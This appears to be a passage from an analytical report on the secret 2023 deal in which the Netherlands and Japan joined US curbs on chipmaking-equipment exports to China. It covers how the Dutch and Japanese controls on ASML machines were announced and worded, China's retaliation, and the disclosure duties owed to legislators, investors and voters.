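On 27 January 2023, Dutch and Japanese officials finished talks in Washington that Sullivan had led. In The Hague that day, Rutte said it was doubtful that any result would be "very visible". He said the topic was so sensitive that his government would communicate about it only "in a very limited way". A reporter asked whether ASML would at least need to know what it could no longer sell. Rutte replied that the government's contacts with the company were private too, according to Reuters' *Dutch PM Rutte* (2023).

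Bloomberg reported the agreement the same day, in a story carried by the South China Morning Post as *Joe Biden wins deal with Netherlands and Japan on China chip curbs*. According to its sources, the three governments did not plan to announce anything. Other news organisations soon confirmed the deal through their own sources, in reports including *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology* (Swanson, 2023) and *Biden’s huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch* (Durbin and Madhani, 2023). On 31 January, Don Graves, the deputy commerce secretary, became the first official to acknowledge a deal. "We can't talk about the deal right now," he told reporters, and suggested that they ask the Dutch and Japanese. Alper and Shepardson (2023), in *U.S. official acknowledges Japan, Netherlands deal to curb chipmaking exports to China*, called this the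 most direct American comment so far.

The table shows what was public by early March 2023, before the Dutch government wrote to parliament, about each of the five things that governments can keep secret separately.

| | What officials said | What unnamed sources said |
|---|---|---|
| That talks were taking place | All three governments confirmed it by December | Japan had begun closed-door discussions by the end of October |
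| What each side asked and offered | Estevez wanted the allies to match the American controls on tools, and offered exemptions in return | Almost nothing |
| That an agreement existed | Graves mentioned "the deal" | Bloomberg's sources said so on the day. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word |
| What it said | Nothing | ASML would stop selling at least some immersion machines to China, Nikon would face similar limits, and the allies would not backfill |
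| That new national rules would result from it | Nothing from The Hague or Tokyo | The two governments would need months to write them |

CSIS's description of the administration as "remarkably leak-proof" was fair when applied to the deal's terms, although news of the deal itself reached the press within hours. ASML said on 29 January that it did not know any details. A month later the Dutch government was still refusing to give them, and the company's investors were worried, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2023).

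The Dutch could not let a licence lapse, as they had in 2019, because ASML needed no licence to export immersion machines. The Wassenaar list covers a lithography machine if its light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, or if it can print features of 45 nanometres or less according to a set formula. EUV machines were therefore on the list. Immersion machines were not, because they use light of exactly 193 nanometres and the formula ignores multiple patterning, in which a chipmaker exposes the same layer several times to print finer features. The government therefore had to write and publish a new rule, and it told parliament so 40 days after the deal.

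The Dutch government could still keep its licensing policy private. CSIS pointed out that the Dutch might never publish a change from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial.

There is little sign that Washington paid for the deal, as it did with France in 1975. When a reporter asked Estevez in October how he would persuade allies to accept losses without compensation, he said he would share intelligence about the threat. In December 2022, however, the United States put SMEE, China's leading lithography company, on the Entity List, which made it harder for the company to buy foreign parts. CSIS thought this probably made the deal easier to accept. The Dutch and Japanese had worried that competitors would take their place in China, and SMEE was the obvious candidate.

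### Two older machines

The new Dutch rule applied to ASML's NXT:2000i and later immersion machines. Washington also wanted to keep slightly older models, the 1970i and 1980i, out of China's most advanced factories. In October 2023 it stopped waiting for the Dutch and issued its own rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). BIS cut the threshold for American content from 25% to zero for certain foreign lithography machines going to factories that make advanced chips. An audit four years earlier had found that US law did not cover ASML's most advanced machine, but now a single American part was enough to bring one of these machines under it.

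Dutch members of parliament asked Schreinemacher whether the Americans had the right to impose the rule. She apparently objected to who was deciding, since she replied that the cabinet did not oppose the rule but that this should happen "in a much more European way", as Reuters' *Dutch lawmakers question new US export restrictions on ASML chip machine* (2023) reported.

The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that the rule made an exception depending on which country exported the machine. The Dutch government used this exception by requiring its own licence for the 1970i and 1980i from 7 September 2024. ASML (2024) explained that it would now apply to the Dutch government for licences instead of the US government. The company called this a technical change and expected no effect on its finances. The change mattered more to the Dutch government, which could once again decide which Dutch machines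 went to China. The United States had gained a Dutch control on two more models without another secret deal.

Meanwhile the two governments were dealing with shipments that the 2023 rule had not yet stopped. ASML still had licences to deliver some newer machines until the end of 2023, and Chinese buyers were rushing to stockpile them. Bloomberg, in a story carried by The Edge Singapore, cited unnamed sources who said American officials had asked ASML to cancel some of the deliveries before the deadline. On 1 January 2024 the company announced that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for two models, affecting a small number of Chinese customers (*Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024)). Neither government has publicly connected the revocation to the American request.

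### The machines already in China

By 2024 China had a large stock of ASML machines that the new controls did not cover, all of which needed maintenance. In April Estevez led a delegation to the Netherlands. The administration was reportedly urging the Dutch to order companies to stop servicing sensitive machines that Chinese customers had bought before the controls took effect (Fortune, *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines*, 2024). Estevez returned in June and then went to Tokyo.

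A US commission on artificial intelligence had already recommended controls in 2021 that would limit the ability of Chinese firms "to repair or replace existing equipment". In October 2022, the United States barred its citizens from helping the most advanced Chinese production lines. Estevez gave calibrating a tool as an example of such help. Dutch engineers, however, could still adjust ASML machines in the same factories.

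A servicing ban is much harder to impose quietly than a sales ban. When the EUV licence lapsed, SMIC failed to receive a machine it had never had. If ASML's engineers stopped coming, a working factory would gradually produce less and its owner would know why, so the Dutch could not present the ban as an administrative delay. A ban would also apply to machines that ASML had sold legally, which might make the company look unreliable to customers outside China too. The Dutch government apparently did not go as far as Washington wanted, since it reportedly still allowed servicing when Kessler, Estevez's successor, threatened unilateral action.

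In December 2024, the United States finally extended its export controls to foreign-made chipmaking machines, as it had done with foreign-made chips two years earlier. The rule exempted partner countries, much as Estevez had promised in 2022. The exemption rewarded Japan and the Netherlands for the controls they had already adopted, and the published rule showed them that Washington could restrict their exports if they dropped those controls.

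### Secrecy, pressure or shared concern

Dutch prime ministers have described the same talks very differently. In January 2023, Mark Rutte said he did not feel under pressure at all. Two years later his successor, Dick Schoof, said that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard" and that the two countries were "aligned" on China policy, according to Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025). Both of Schoof's statements can be true, so the open question is how much the pressure changed what the Dutch would have done anyway.

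The Dutch had good reasons of their own to worry about China. A company founded by former ASML employees had stolen ASML's software, and Chinese firms had bought several Dutch technology companies, including the chipmaker Nexperia. OSW's *The European front of the war over microchips* (2023) describes how the Netherlands adopted powers in May 2023 to block foreign takeovers in strategic sectors. Those powers would not have satisfied an American request about lithography, so they are decent evidence that Dutch concern was real. But that concern was not enough by itself to stop the EUV sale, because the Dutch approved it in 2018 and changed course only after Washington intervened. It is not publicly known whether the intelligence report changed Rutte's mind or only showed him how much the Americans cared.

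The four main requests to the Netherlands give a rough test of how much American jurisdiction mattered.

| Request | Could US law reach it? | What the Dutch did |
|---|---|---|
| One EUV machine, 2018–19 | No, according to the audit | Let the licence lapse |
| Newer immersion machines, 2022–23 | Washington had not claimed it, but might have | Introduced their own licence requirement |
| The 1970i and 1980i, 2023–24 | Yes, for advanced factories, from October 2023 | Took over the licensing within 11 months |
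| Servicing, 2024 | Only if American citizens did the work | Reportedly still allowed it later |

US jurisdiction almost certainly explains the outcome for the 1970i and 1980i. It can't explain the EUV case unless the Dutch feared a rule that did not yet exist. It probably helped in January 2023, when the Dutch and Japanese knew that Washington could extend the foreign direct product rule to machines. Servicing also fits this explanation, because the United States had the least legal reach there and made the least progress. But servicing was also the most provocative request, and it might have failed anyway.

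Cost probably mattered more than any of the governments said. ASML could not meet demand for its machines in 2022. It said that November that even a total ban on equipment sales to China would not change its financial outlook to 2030, because it could sell other customers the 15% of its backlog meant for Chinese ones. The Dutch government was therefore giving up much less than the company's $2.4 billion of annual sales to China.

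Secrecy seems to have affected the form of the deal more than whether the allies agreed to it. CSIS thought that respecting the allies' wish for secrecy was one reason the United States got its agreement. But if Japan and the Netherlands had needed to keep the deal hidden from China, they would probably have withdrawn in December 2022, when Bloomberg published the agreement in principle, just as Sweden left its arrangement with Washington when exposure became certain. Instead, they signed up six weeks later. They kept the right not to acknowledge the agreement, which let their ministers present the new controls as national policy. That may have mattered a lot to them, but it seems unlikely that either government would have refused the deal without it.

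The Dutch were probably willing to deny China the most advanced machines, and American pressure probably determined how soon they did it and how far down ASML's product range they went. This explanation is less certain for Japan. Tokyo Electron made 26% of its equipment sales, about $3.7 billion, in China, so Japan had more to lose than the Netherlands. Yet Japan agreed at the same time, and almost nothing has leaked about why.

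## Announcing the controls: timing, wording and retaliation

After the deal of 27 January 2023, ASML, Nikon and Tokyo Electron could keep shipping machines to China until their own governments issued rules. Those governments still had to decide how much notice to give and what to say in public about China and the United States.

### Seven months from deal to rule

The Dutch announced their controls first, but Japan's took effect first. The table counts the days from the deal.

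| | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Minister announces the controls | 8 March 2023 (day 40) | 31 March 2023 (day 63) |
| Government publishes the final rule | 30 June (day 154) | 23 May (day 116) |
| Rule takes effect | 1 September (day 217) | 23 July (day 177) |

A joint announcement would have confirmed the deal, but announcing on separate dates left the Dutch to face Beijing's reaction alone for three weeks. On 20 March, before Japan had announced anything, China's ambassador in The Hague, Tan Jian, told a Dutch newspaper that the controls would "not be without consequences", according to CSIS.

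The wait was partly procedural, because Japan put a draft out for public comment and the Dutch had to write an order and inform the European Commission. It was also partly deliberate, as Schreinemacher, the Dutch trade minister, wanted companies to have "the time they need to adapt", according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023).

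The early notice was vague, though. In March the Dutch government announced only that it would control the "most advanced" immersion machines. ASML said the same day, in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), that it had no exact definition and took the phrase to mean the NXT:2000i and later models.

ASML had guessed correctly, but it had to wait until 30 June for the definition. The order appeared in the government gazette, the Staatscourant, as *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), and it applies two tests to immersion machines. One uses the same formula as the Wassenaar list to work out the smallest feature a machine can print:

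smallest feature = constant × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. An immersion machine uses light of 193 nanometres and has an aperture of 1.35. The Wassenaar list sets the constant at 0.35, so the formula gives 50 nanometres, and the machine is not controlled because the limit is 45. The Dutch set the constant at 0.25, which gives 36 nanometres. That change alone would have brought every modern immersion machine under control. But the other test limits the controls to machines that can align each new layer with the last to within 1.5 nanometres, which exempted the older 1970i and 1980i.

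### Naming China, and naming Washington

Schreinemacher's letter of 8 March, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, 2023), named none of the other countries involved. But she wrote that the Netherlands had held talks with "international partners", and that the talks had also shown a need for extra national controls. A careful reader could see that other governments had influenced the decision.

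Schreinemacher was a little more open when members of parliament pressed her. In Eppink and Schreinemacher (2023), *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, a set of written questions and answers from April, she explained that she had not mentioned China because Dutch export control policy was country-neutral, but that officials would consider the country of destination when assessing each licence application. She also listed the United States, Japan and South Korea among the countries with which the Netherlands was discussing the subject at length. In her letter of 21 April (Schreinemacher, 2023), which has the same title as the first, she said that the Netherlands was also discussing the measures with China.

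Japan was quicker to name its partners and firmer in denying that it had followed them. The trade ministry's written statement mentioned neither China nor the United States, according to the BBC's *US-China chip war*. But at the press conference on 31 March, a reporter asked the trade minister, Nishimura, whether he had China in mind. He answered that he had exchanged opinions with the United States and the Netherlands, and that Japan considered its measure necessary in light of those exchanges. He also insisted that Japan did not intend to "follow suit" with the American rule, since the content was different (METI, *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)*, 2023).

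One real difference was that the Japanese rule covered every destination, though it treated them very differently. Exporters could use a simplified procedure for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, while sales to China needed individual licences, according to Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023). The headline describes the rule as written "with exports to China in mind". Nishimura could still point out that about 160 countries were in the same position as China.

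Neutral wording also had a legal advantage. China had challenged the American controls at the World Trade Organization, calling them "discriminatory and disguised trade restrictions". A rule that covers all destinations is harder to attack in that way. It can mean more paperwork, because harmless exports need licences too, but so few Dutch firms made the listed equipment that this hardly mattered. The Dutch government expected 24 licence applications at the start and 20 a year after that, and put the cost to companies at no more than €334,000 initially and €54,000 a year.

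The two lists differed mostly because the countries make different things. Japan's 23 items comprised 11 for depositing thin films, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for heat treatment and inspection, according to the IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors*. The Dutch list had six kinds of equipment, with one for lithography, three for deposition, and two concerning the thin membranes that protect the patterns in EUV machines from dust. Schreinemacher told parliament that her measure dealt only with Dutch technologies. That was accurate, but one would also expect it if three suppliers had divided up a shared list.

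Still, the talk of national policy had some basis. In June 2021, over a year before the American controls, an official Japanese advisory council had recommended closer cooperation with like-minded countries. CISTEC's *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), a summary by a Japanese trade-control centre, treats the 23 items as a first step towards that cooperation.

The companies had less reason to be discreet. When the United States updated its rules in October 2023, ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, told investors that part of the update carried out "the trilateral agreement between the Dutch, Japanese, and US governments" (Insider Monkey, *ASML Holding N.V. (NASDAQ:ASML) Q3 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2023). The Dutch and Japanese rules were already in force by then, so little of what he disclosed could still be stopped.

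### What China bought in the meantime

A rival that learns of a control months in advance can stock up. ASML's own figures seem at first to show exactly that.

| Quarter | China's share of ASML's machine sales | Approximate value | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2023 | 8% | €0.4 billion | Both governments announce |
| April–June 2023 | 24% | €1.3 billion | Both publish final rules |
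| July–September 2023 | 46% | €2.4 billion | Both rules take effect |
| October–December 2023 | 39% | €2.2 billion | ASML ships newer models under existing licences |
| January–March 2024 | 49% | €2.0 billion | Those shipments have ended |
| April–June 2024 | Almost half | €2.3 billion | No new Dutch rule |
| July–September 2024 | 47% | €2.8 billion | Dutch licensing extends to two older models |
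| October–December 2024 | 27% | €1.9 billion | New American rule on foreign machines |

The 2023 shares come from TrendForce and Counterpoint Research. The 2024 shares come from the South China Morning Post's *Chip equipment giant ASML misses orders forecast, but China sales hold up*, a Bloomberg story carried by AJOT, and ASML's *Presentation Investor Relations Q4 FY 2024* (2025). Most of the values are these shares multiplied by the machine sales in ASML's *Financial statements US GAAP Q3 2024* and *Financial statements US GAAP Q4 2024*. The first two values assume that total sales were equal in both quarters.

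Chinese customs data show the same surge. Imports of chipmaking equipment from all countries rose 93% in the third quarter of 2023, to $8.7 billion, and lithography imports from the Netherlands grew more than sixfold, according to China Economic Review's *China imports of chipmaking equipment up 93%*. At least two factors besides stockpiling contributed to the increase.

Many of the machines filled old orders. Wennink told investors in October 2023 that Chinese customers had booked most of that year's deliveries in 2022. ASML had been able to supply well under half of what they ordered over the previous two years. When customers elsewhere postponed their purchases, it used the free capacity to work through the backlog. Jan-Peter Kleinhans, a researcher at a Berlin think tank, said in TechNode (2023) that ASML needed about 18 months to deliver a machine, so those shipped in late 2023 had been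 ordered in mid-2022.

These lead times limit how much harm an early announcement can do. A chipmaker that ordered a new machine on the day of the Dutch letter could not have expected it before about September 2024, a year after the rule took effect. The notice period mainly gave ASML time to deliver machines that Chinese customers had already ordered. Seven months' notice would do much more harm with equipment that a supplier can ship from stock, such as spare parts.

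However, an order's date doesn't show why the buyer placed it. Chinese chipmakers already expected controls in 2022, so some of that year's orders were probably precautionary. ASML also had good reason to describe its sales as routine while American officials were asking it to cancel some of them.

Ordinary demand could also explain the surge. Worldwide equipment sales fell 11% in the third quarter of 2023, while Chinese factories making older types of chip kept buying, according to SEMI (2023), the industry's trade association. If the surge had been mostly a rush to buy restricted models before the Dutch rule blocked them, sales to China should have collapsed in January 2024, when ASML could no longer ship them. Sales barely fell, and by the third quarter of 2024 they had reached a record high. The Bloomberg story described the machines that ASML sold to China in the second quarter as unrestricted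 older systems.

More recent figures also suggest that ASML is mostly right that Chinese demand is real. China accounted for 23% of ASML's machine sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*. That is about €1.9 billion, close to the quarterly figures for late 2023 and early 2024. China's share is lower now mainly because other customers are buying far more. Buyers who had filled their warehouses in 2023 would not normally still be buying at that rate three years later. They may, however, have been stockpiling ahead of one new rule after another, and Bloomberg reported that fear of further controls partly drove the 2024 purchases.

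The evidence for a rush on Japanese equipment is weaker. In June 2023, the last full month before Japan's rule took effect, China imported $804 million of chipmaking equipment from Japan, 41.6% more than in May but 10.5% less than in June 2022, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. China's total equipment imports don't show a rush before the two rules either. From January to July, they were $21.6 billion in 2022, $18 billion in 2023 and $25.9 billion in 2024, according to customs data compiled by Bloomberg and reported by Mobile World Live.

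The main harm from the delay was therefore that newer immersion machines reached China between the deal and the end of 2023. ASML's regional figures don't separate these from older models, but its machine sales to China for all of 2023 came to about €6.4 billion, so the newer ones were worth less than that, perhaps much less. Still, one machine can print chips for many years, and the US government most wanted to keep the newest ones out of China.

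The South China Morning Post reported that ASML could ship the restricted models under existing licences until the end of the year, so the effective cut-off for all but a few machines was day 338, not day 217. ASML expected no licences to ship those models to China in 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *ASML Not Expecting Licenses for Several Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2024).

A government can move much faster. When the Dutch took over the licensing of the 1970i and 1980i, the new minister, Reinette Klever, announced the change on 6 September 2024 and it applied the next day, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). ASML needed little time to adapt because it had already been dealing with American licences for those machines. The government again gave more notice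 for the next expansion, publishing the rule on 15 January 2025 to take effect on 1 April. Existing licences continued on their old terms, according to the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025).

In 2023 the Dutch government could perhaps have drafted the rule in private and published it with immediate effect. That would have left no time for deliveries between the announcement and the start of the controls, but parliament and the other EU governments would have learned of a major policy change only after it had happened. A less drastic option would have been to require licences for the newest machines at once and allow more time for everything else.

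### China's responses, in order

China's first response to the allies was verbal. After the Dutch announcement, it made a formal complaint, asking the Netherlands not to "follow the abuse of export control measures by certain countries". China's foreign ministry also threatened to retaliate against the Netherlands and Japan. In early April Qin Gang, the foreign minister, told his Japanese counterpart that Japan "should not help a villain do evil". Nishimura replied to the Chinese protests that Japan would respond under international rules to any improper measure, according to METI's transcript of another press conference (2023).

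China aimed its formal measures that spring at American targets. It opened a security review of the memory-chip maker Micron at the end of March, and in May it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying the company's products. Two days later, its commerce ministry called Japan's final rule an abuse of export controls and urged Japan to drop it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Takes Issue With Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls* (2023). When the Dutch rule came out on 30 June, Beijing condemned the United States for "coercing" other countries, Jiang reported in the South China Morning Post.

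On 3 July 2023, China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, from 1 August. A Kyodo story carried by Nordot called this apparent retaliation for the American controls. The requirement applied to all destinations, and Chinese officials denied that it was aimed at any particular country, as the Dutch and Japanese had of their own controls. It affected the allies at least as much as the United States, since Japan, Germany and the Netherlands had been the main buyers of Chinese gallium in 2022.

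In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that senior Chinese officials had repeatedly warned Japan in meetings that China would retaliate severely if Japan further restricted the sale and servicing of equipment. Toyota had reportedly told the Japanese government that it feared losing access to critical minerals. That December, a day after Washington issued its new equipment rule, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. This time China named the country it was targeting and did not extend the ban to Japan or the Netherlands.

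China's harshest measure against the Netherlands was its 2025 ban on exports from the Chinese operations of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, had used a 1952 law to take powers over Nexperia's decisions because he feared it would move technology and production out of Europe. China imposed the ban on 4 October, and European carmakers soon warned that they would run out of parts. China later eased the ban, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November.

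The United States was involved in this case too. Wingtech was on the American Entity List, and the United States extended the list's restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries the day before Karremans acted. Dutch court papers later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive to qualify for an exemption.

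### Whether the careful wording helped

China took formal measures against the United States, which had openly named it as a target, but mostly limited itself to protests and warnings against the two allies, which had not. This is the best evidence that the allies' wording reduced retaliation. However, the United States had also acted first, restricted far more goods and persuaded the allies to join, so China would have had good reason to treat it more harshly whatever the allies' rules said.

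Neutral wording may have worked by sparing Beijing a public challenge that it would have felt obliged to answer. This resembles Kurizaki's point about private threats, but nobody outside the Chinese government can check whether it happened. The wording can't have worked by hiding the deal from China, because newspapers had reported it within hours and Chinese officials referred to American pressure in their protests.

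China announced its gallium and germanium controls three days after the Dutch published their rule, three weeks before Japan's took effect and three days before the US treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, arrived in Beijing, so it could have been responding to any or all of the three governments. Other Chinese measures are even harder to link to the export controls. China banned Japanese seafood a month after Japan's rule took effect, but its stated reason, the release of treated water from the Fukushima nuclear plant, is probably enough to explain the ban.

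The later cases suggest that China cared more about what the allies did than about how they described it. China reportedly warned Japan about further restrictions rather than further statements. In the Nexperia dispute, China blocked the exports eight days before the Dutch government made its order public on 12 October, so the publicity can't have caused the retaliation. But taking control of a Chinese-owned company is much more provocative than refusing to sell a machine, so the case is weak evidence of how China would have reacted to a more openly worded export control.

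Self-interest probably explains China's restraint in 2023 better than the wording does. CSIS observed that China preferred measures that did it little harm. Punishing the Netherlands would have hurt China, because ASML was delivering more than €2 billion of machines there each quarter, including the newest models that it could still ship until the end of December. If Beijing had retaliated against ASML or provoked the Dutch government into cancelling licences, Chinese chipmakers would have lost machines they had already ordered. The long delay that let those machines through may therefore have given the Dutch some protection from retaliation.

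## Answering to parliaments, companies and voters

The Dutch and Japanese governments probably chose their words in 2023 with Beijing in mind, but legislators, companies and voters at home had to rely on the same words. Each of the three governments behind the January deal has some duty to disclose. The duty mainly covers the agreement itself under American law and the draft rule under Japanese law, while Dutch ministers have more freedom to decide what to tell parliament and how.

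### What American law requires

A US president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, so presidents usually make executive agreements instead, which bind the country under international law without a Senate vote. Between 1939 and 1989 the United States concluded 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements (Bradley 2024, *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements*). Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 so that it would at least see these agreements. But successive administrations held that the act did not apply to non-binding understandings, the kind export-control officials usually reach.

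Congress narrowed this gap in December 2022. Every month, the State Department must now send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the text of each new agreement and each "qualifying non-binding instrument". An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either committee asks for it in writing. The department must also publish the texts, generally within 120 days. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), these duties begin only when the governments finalise a text, so the talks can stay private. A written understanding with the Netherlands and Japan about chipmaking equipment would almost certainly be significant enough to qualify, but several exceptions could still keep it from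 the public.

| Kind of agreement | What Congress receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Binding agreement, written or oral | The text (officials must write down an oral one) | The text |
| Significant non-binding text | The text | The text |
| Either of these, with classified information in it | The text, in a classified annex | Nothing |
| Non-binding text made under defence or intelligence authorities | Nothing under this act | Nothing under this act |
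| Oral non-binding understanding | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |

The act exempts any instrument that contains classified information, so one classified paragraph may be enough to keep the whole text off the website.

Congress may not have intended the gap for oral understandings. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) notes that Congress told officials to write down binding oral agreements but not non-binding ones, and that a court might treat the omission as deliberate. An administration that wants to avoid telling Congress about an understanding therefore has a reason to leave it unwritten, as the Swiss and Americans did in 1951.

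The amendments took effect on 19 September 2023, too late for the January deal and after both allies' rules had come into force. Congress can still ask for some texts itself. In April 2025 the senior minority member of the Senate committee requested the American arrangement with El Salvador for detaining people removed from the United States, and the State Department included the diplomatic notes in its May report. But the secretary of state had already announced that arrangement, and a senator can't easily ask for an understanding that nobody has mentioned.

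Compliance is uneven too. GAO's *International Commitments* (2026), an audit for Congress, found that the department had reported 90 of 311 agreements and instruments late between October 2023 and March 2025, by an average of 2.3 monthly reports. The department published an estimated 78% of non-binding instruments on time, against 38% of binding agreements, but the figure for non-binding instruments covers only those it knew about. Each agency judges whether its own understandings are significant, and the department does not ask agencies to confirm that they have left nothing out. If the Commerce Department had treated a conversation about lithography as routine, GAO would have had little chance of finding it.

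Outsiders may now be able to enforce publication. The publisher of Lawfare, a national security website, has sued the department over late and missing texts, and in August 2026 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. Even if the publisher wins, the department can keep exempt texts off its website.

### What Dutch ministers tell parliament

The Dutch constitution requires ministers to give members of parliament the information they ask for, unless this would harm the interests of the state. In November 2022, one member's office proposed asking trade minister Schreinemacher for a "(confidential)" letter about the talks with the United States and Japan, according to the Tweede Kamer's *E-mailprocedure brief VS exportbeleid*. The member wanted the letter before officials briefed parliament, to take part in the briefing with the right information.

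Schreinemacher replied on 1 December with a public letter and a confidential annex that only members could read, at parliament's information office. Officials gave closed briefings that day and a week later. The public letter, in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2022), explained how the government assessed chip-related exports and how the American rules of October affected Dutch companies, mainly through their American subsidiaries and staff. Members had also asked what position the other governments were taking, but she refused to answer because the talks between governments were confidential.

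Schreinemacher followed the same pattern on 8 March 2023, when parliament received her public letter and a closed technical briefing. In February, a member had asked when she would tell parliament what the government had agreed with ASML about exports to China. In April, she answered by referring him to the letter and the briefing.

Dutch members received information before the deal, which the American act does not provide for. The December briefings took place seven or eight weeks before officials finished the talks in Washington, early enough for a majority to tell the minister not to proceed. But the minister chose what to put in the annex, whereas the American act calls for the full text. Members also could not use what they learned in closed briefings in open debate, so an opposition party might have had a good objection that it could not explain to voters.

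Ministers have used the same confidentiality to withhold what China told them. In 2024 members of parliament asked whether Beijing had threatened to close its market to ASML. Klever (2024), by then trade minister, answered that the cabinet could not discuss confidential diplomatic talks. This made it hard for parliament to weigh the likely cost of further controls.

The EU's dual-use regulation required the government to notify the European Commission and the other member states of the rule itself. Those states could then apply the control too. In the March letter, which appears in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), Schreinemacher wrote that no country had yet done so. She doubted that many would follow the Dutch soon, since few had such machines.

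The letter also promised to propose the controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement, where proposals and discussions are confidential. The public would therefore have had less to read under the multilateral route than under the national one. But the Dutch control was a ministerial order, which did not need parliament's approval, though members could question the text and try to pass a motion against it.

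### What the Japanese public could comment on

Since 2005, Japan's Administrative Procedure Law has required agencies to publish draft orders and ask the public for opinions before making them final, according to OIEA's *Japan's Public Comment System*. The trade ministry, METI, took comments on the 23 types of equipment from 31 March to 29 April 2023. Anyone could comment through a website, by email or by post, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japan to strengthen its export control regulations*.

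China's semiconductor industry association sent METI objections to each of the 23 items, according to the Chinese news site 环球网's *中国半导体行业协会严正声明!* (2023). It complained that the list went far beyond international lists, that vague wording could affect older types of chip, and that Japanese firms would lose the profits that paid for their research. It also threatened to call on the Chinese government to respond if Japan went ahead.

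CISTEC, the Japanese trade-control centre, supported the controls but was unhappy with how the economy ministry, METI, explained them. It preferred Japan's published list to the American approach of restricting whatever goes to certain factories, because companies could more easily tell what the list covered. But CISTEC's *貨物等省令一部改正による半導体製造装置の２３管理品目追加に関する意見* (2023) asked METI to make clear that the measure was part of cooperation among like-minded countries. CISTEC had understood it that way, and was "somewhat perplexed" to hear the ministry present it differently.

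The request seems not to have changed the official reason. In March the minister had said that Japan was supplementing the Wassenaar list and taking account of related countries' latest export controls. METI's *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023), the summary it issued with the final rule in May, repeats this almost word for word. Under the procedure, people could argue about every machine on the list, but the ministry did not have to say what it had agreed in Washington.

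### What companies tell investors

A listed company can make an agreement public before any government does. EU law requires it to publish as soon as possible any inside information that directly concerns it, meaning precise, non-public information that would probably move its share price. The company may delay to protect a legitimate interest, but only while it can keep the information confidential, so a newspaper story may force it to decide within hours whether to publish.

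Earlier in the week of the deal, ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, said that "nothing has changed" and that the company was waiting for the governments, Asia Financial reported. Bloomberg first reported the deal on Friday 27 January. That night an ASML spokesperson told CNN that "steps have been made towards an agreement between governments", according to eeNews Europe's *Japan, Netherlands agree to help US limit exports to China*. ASML (2023) published the same words the next day. The Dutch government was still declining to say much, and no American official acknowledged the deal until four days after the comment to CNN.

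ASML also said it understood that the measures would cover advanced lithography tools but would not be limited to them. This was more than any of the three governments had said, although the phrase "steps towards an agreement" is cautious and the company may have known little beyond what was in the press.

ASML may not have had to say anything about the agreement. It expected no material effect on its 2023 results, and information that doesn't matter to the share price is not inside information. But its shares were down about 2.5% on Monday morning, so some investors were evidently worried, and the company could hardly reassure them about the agreement's effects without mentioning it.

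In February 2023, ASML's *Annual Report 2022*, which Dutch law treats as regulated information for investors, referred to "this agreement", whose terms "remain confidential for now". Schreinemacher's letter to parliament came three weeks later. For almost four months after that, investors had only ASML's guess about which of its machines the controls would cover.

Several Japanese equipment makers told Reuters that they knew of no contact from the authorities about new restrictions. METI had still announced nothing at the end of February, according to Mayer Brown (2023). A government can protect a secret by not telling its companies, which then have nothing to disclose, but it has to draft the control list without the engineers who know the machines. The Dutch government, by contrast, chose to work closely with its companies on the measures.

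Investors care mainly about sales, so company statements are unlikely to reveal what Washington offered the Dutch or how firm the Dutch commitment was. But the statements make it hard to hide an agreement that affects a large listed company. A government that asked the company to say nothing would be asking it to take a legal risk on the government's behalf.

### How voters react to secrecy

Secrecy may cost a government some support at home, depending partly on the reason it gives. Myrick (2023), in *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, studied this with a survey experiment, in which respondents read randomly assigned versions of a text so that the researcher can compare their answers. The respondents were adults in the United States. Myrick first examined their attitudes to secrecy in security agreements and in economic ones. She then varied the government's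 reason for negotiating in secret:

- Secrecy made the talks more likely to succeed.
- The talks involved sensitive information.
- The government expected criticism from opponents at home.
- The government expected criticism from opponents abroad.

Respondents generally disliked secrecy. They found it more acceptable when it protected sensitive information or helped the governments reach an agreement, and less acceptable when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home.

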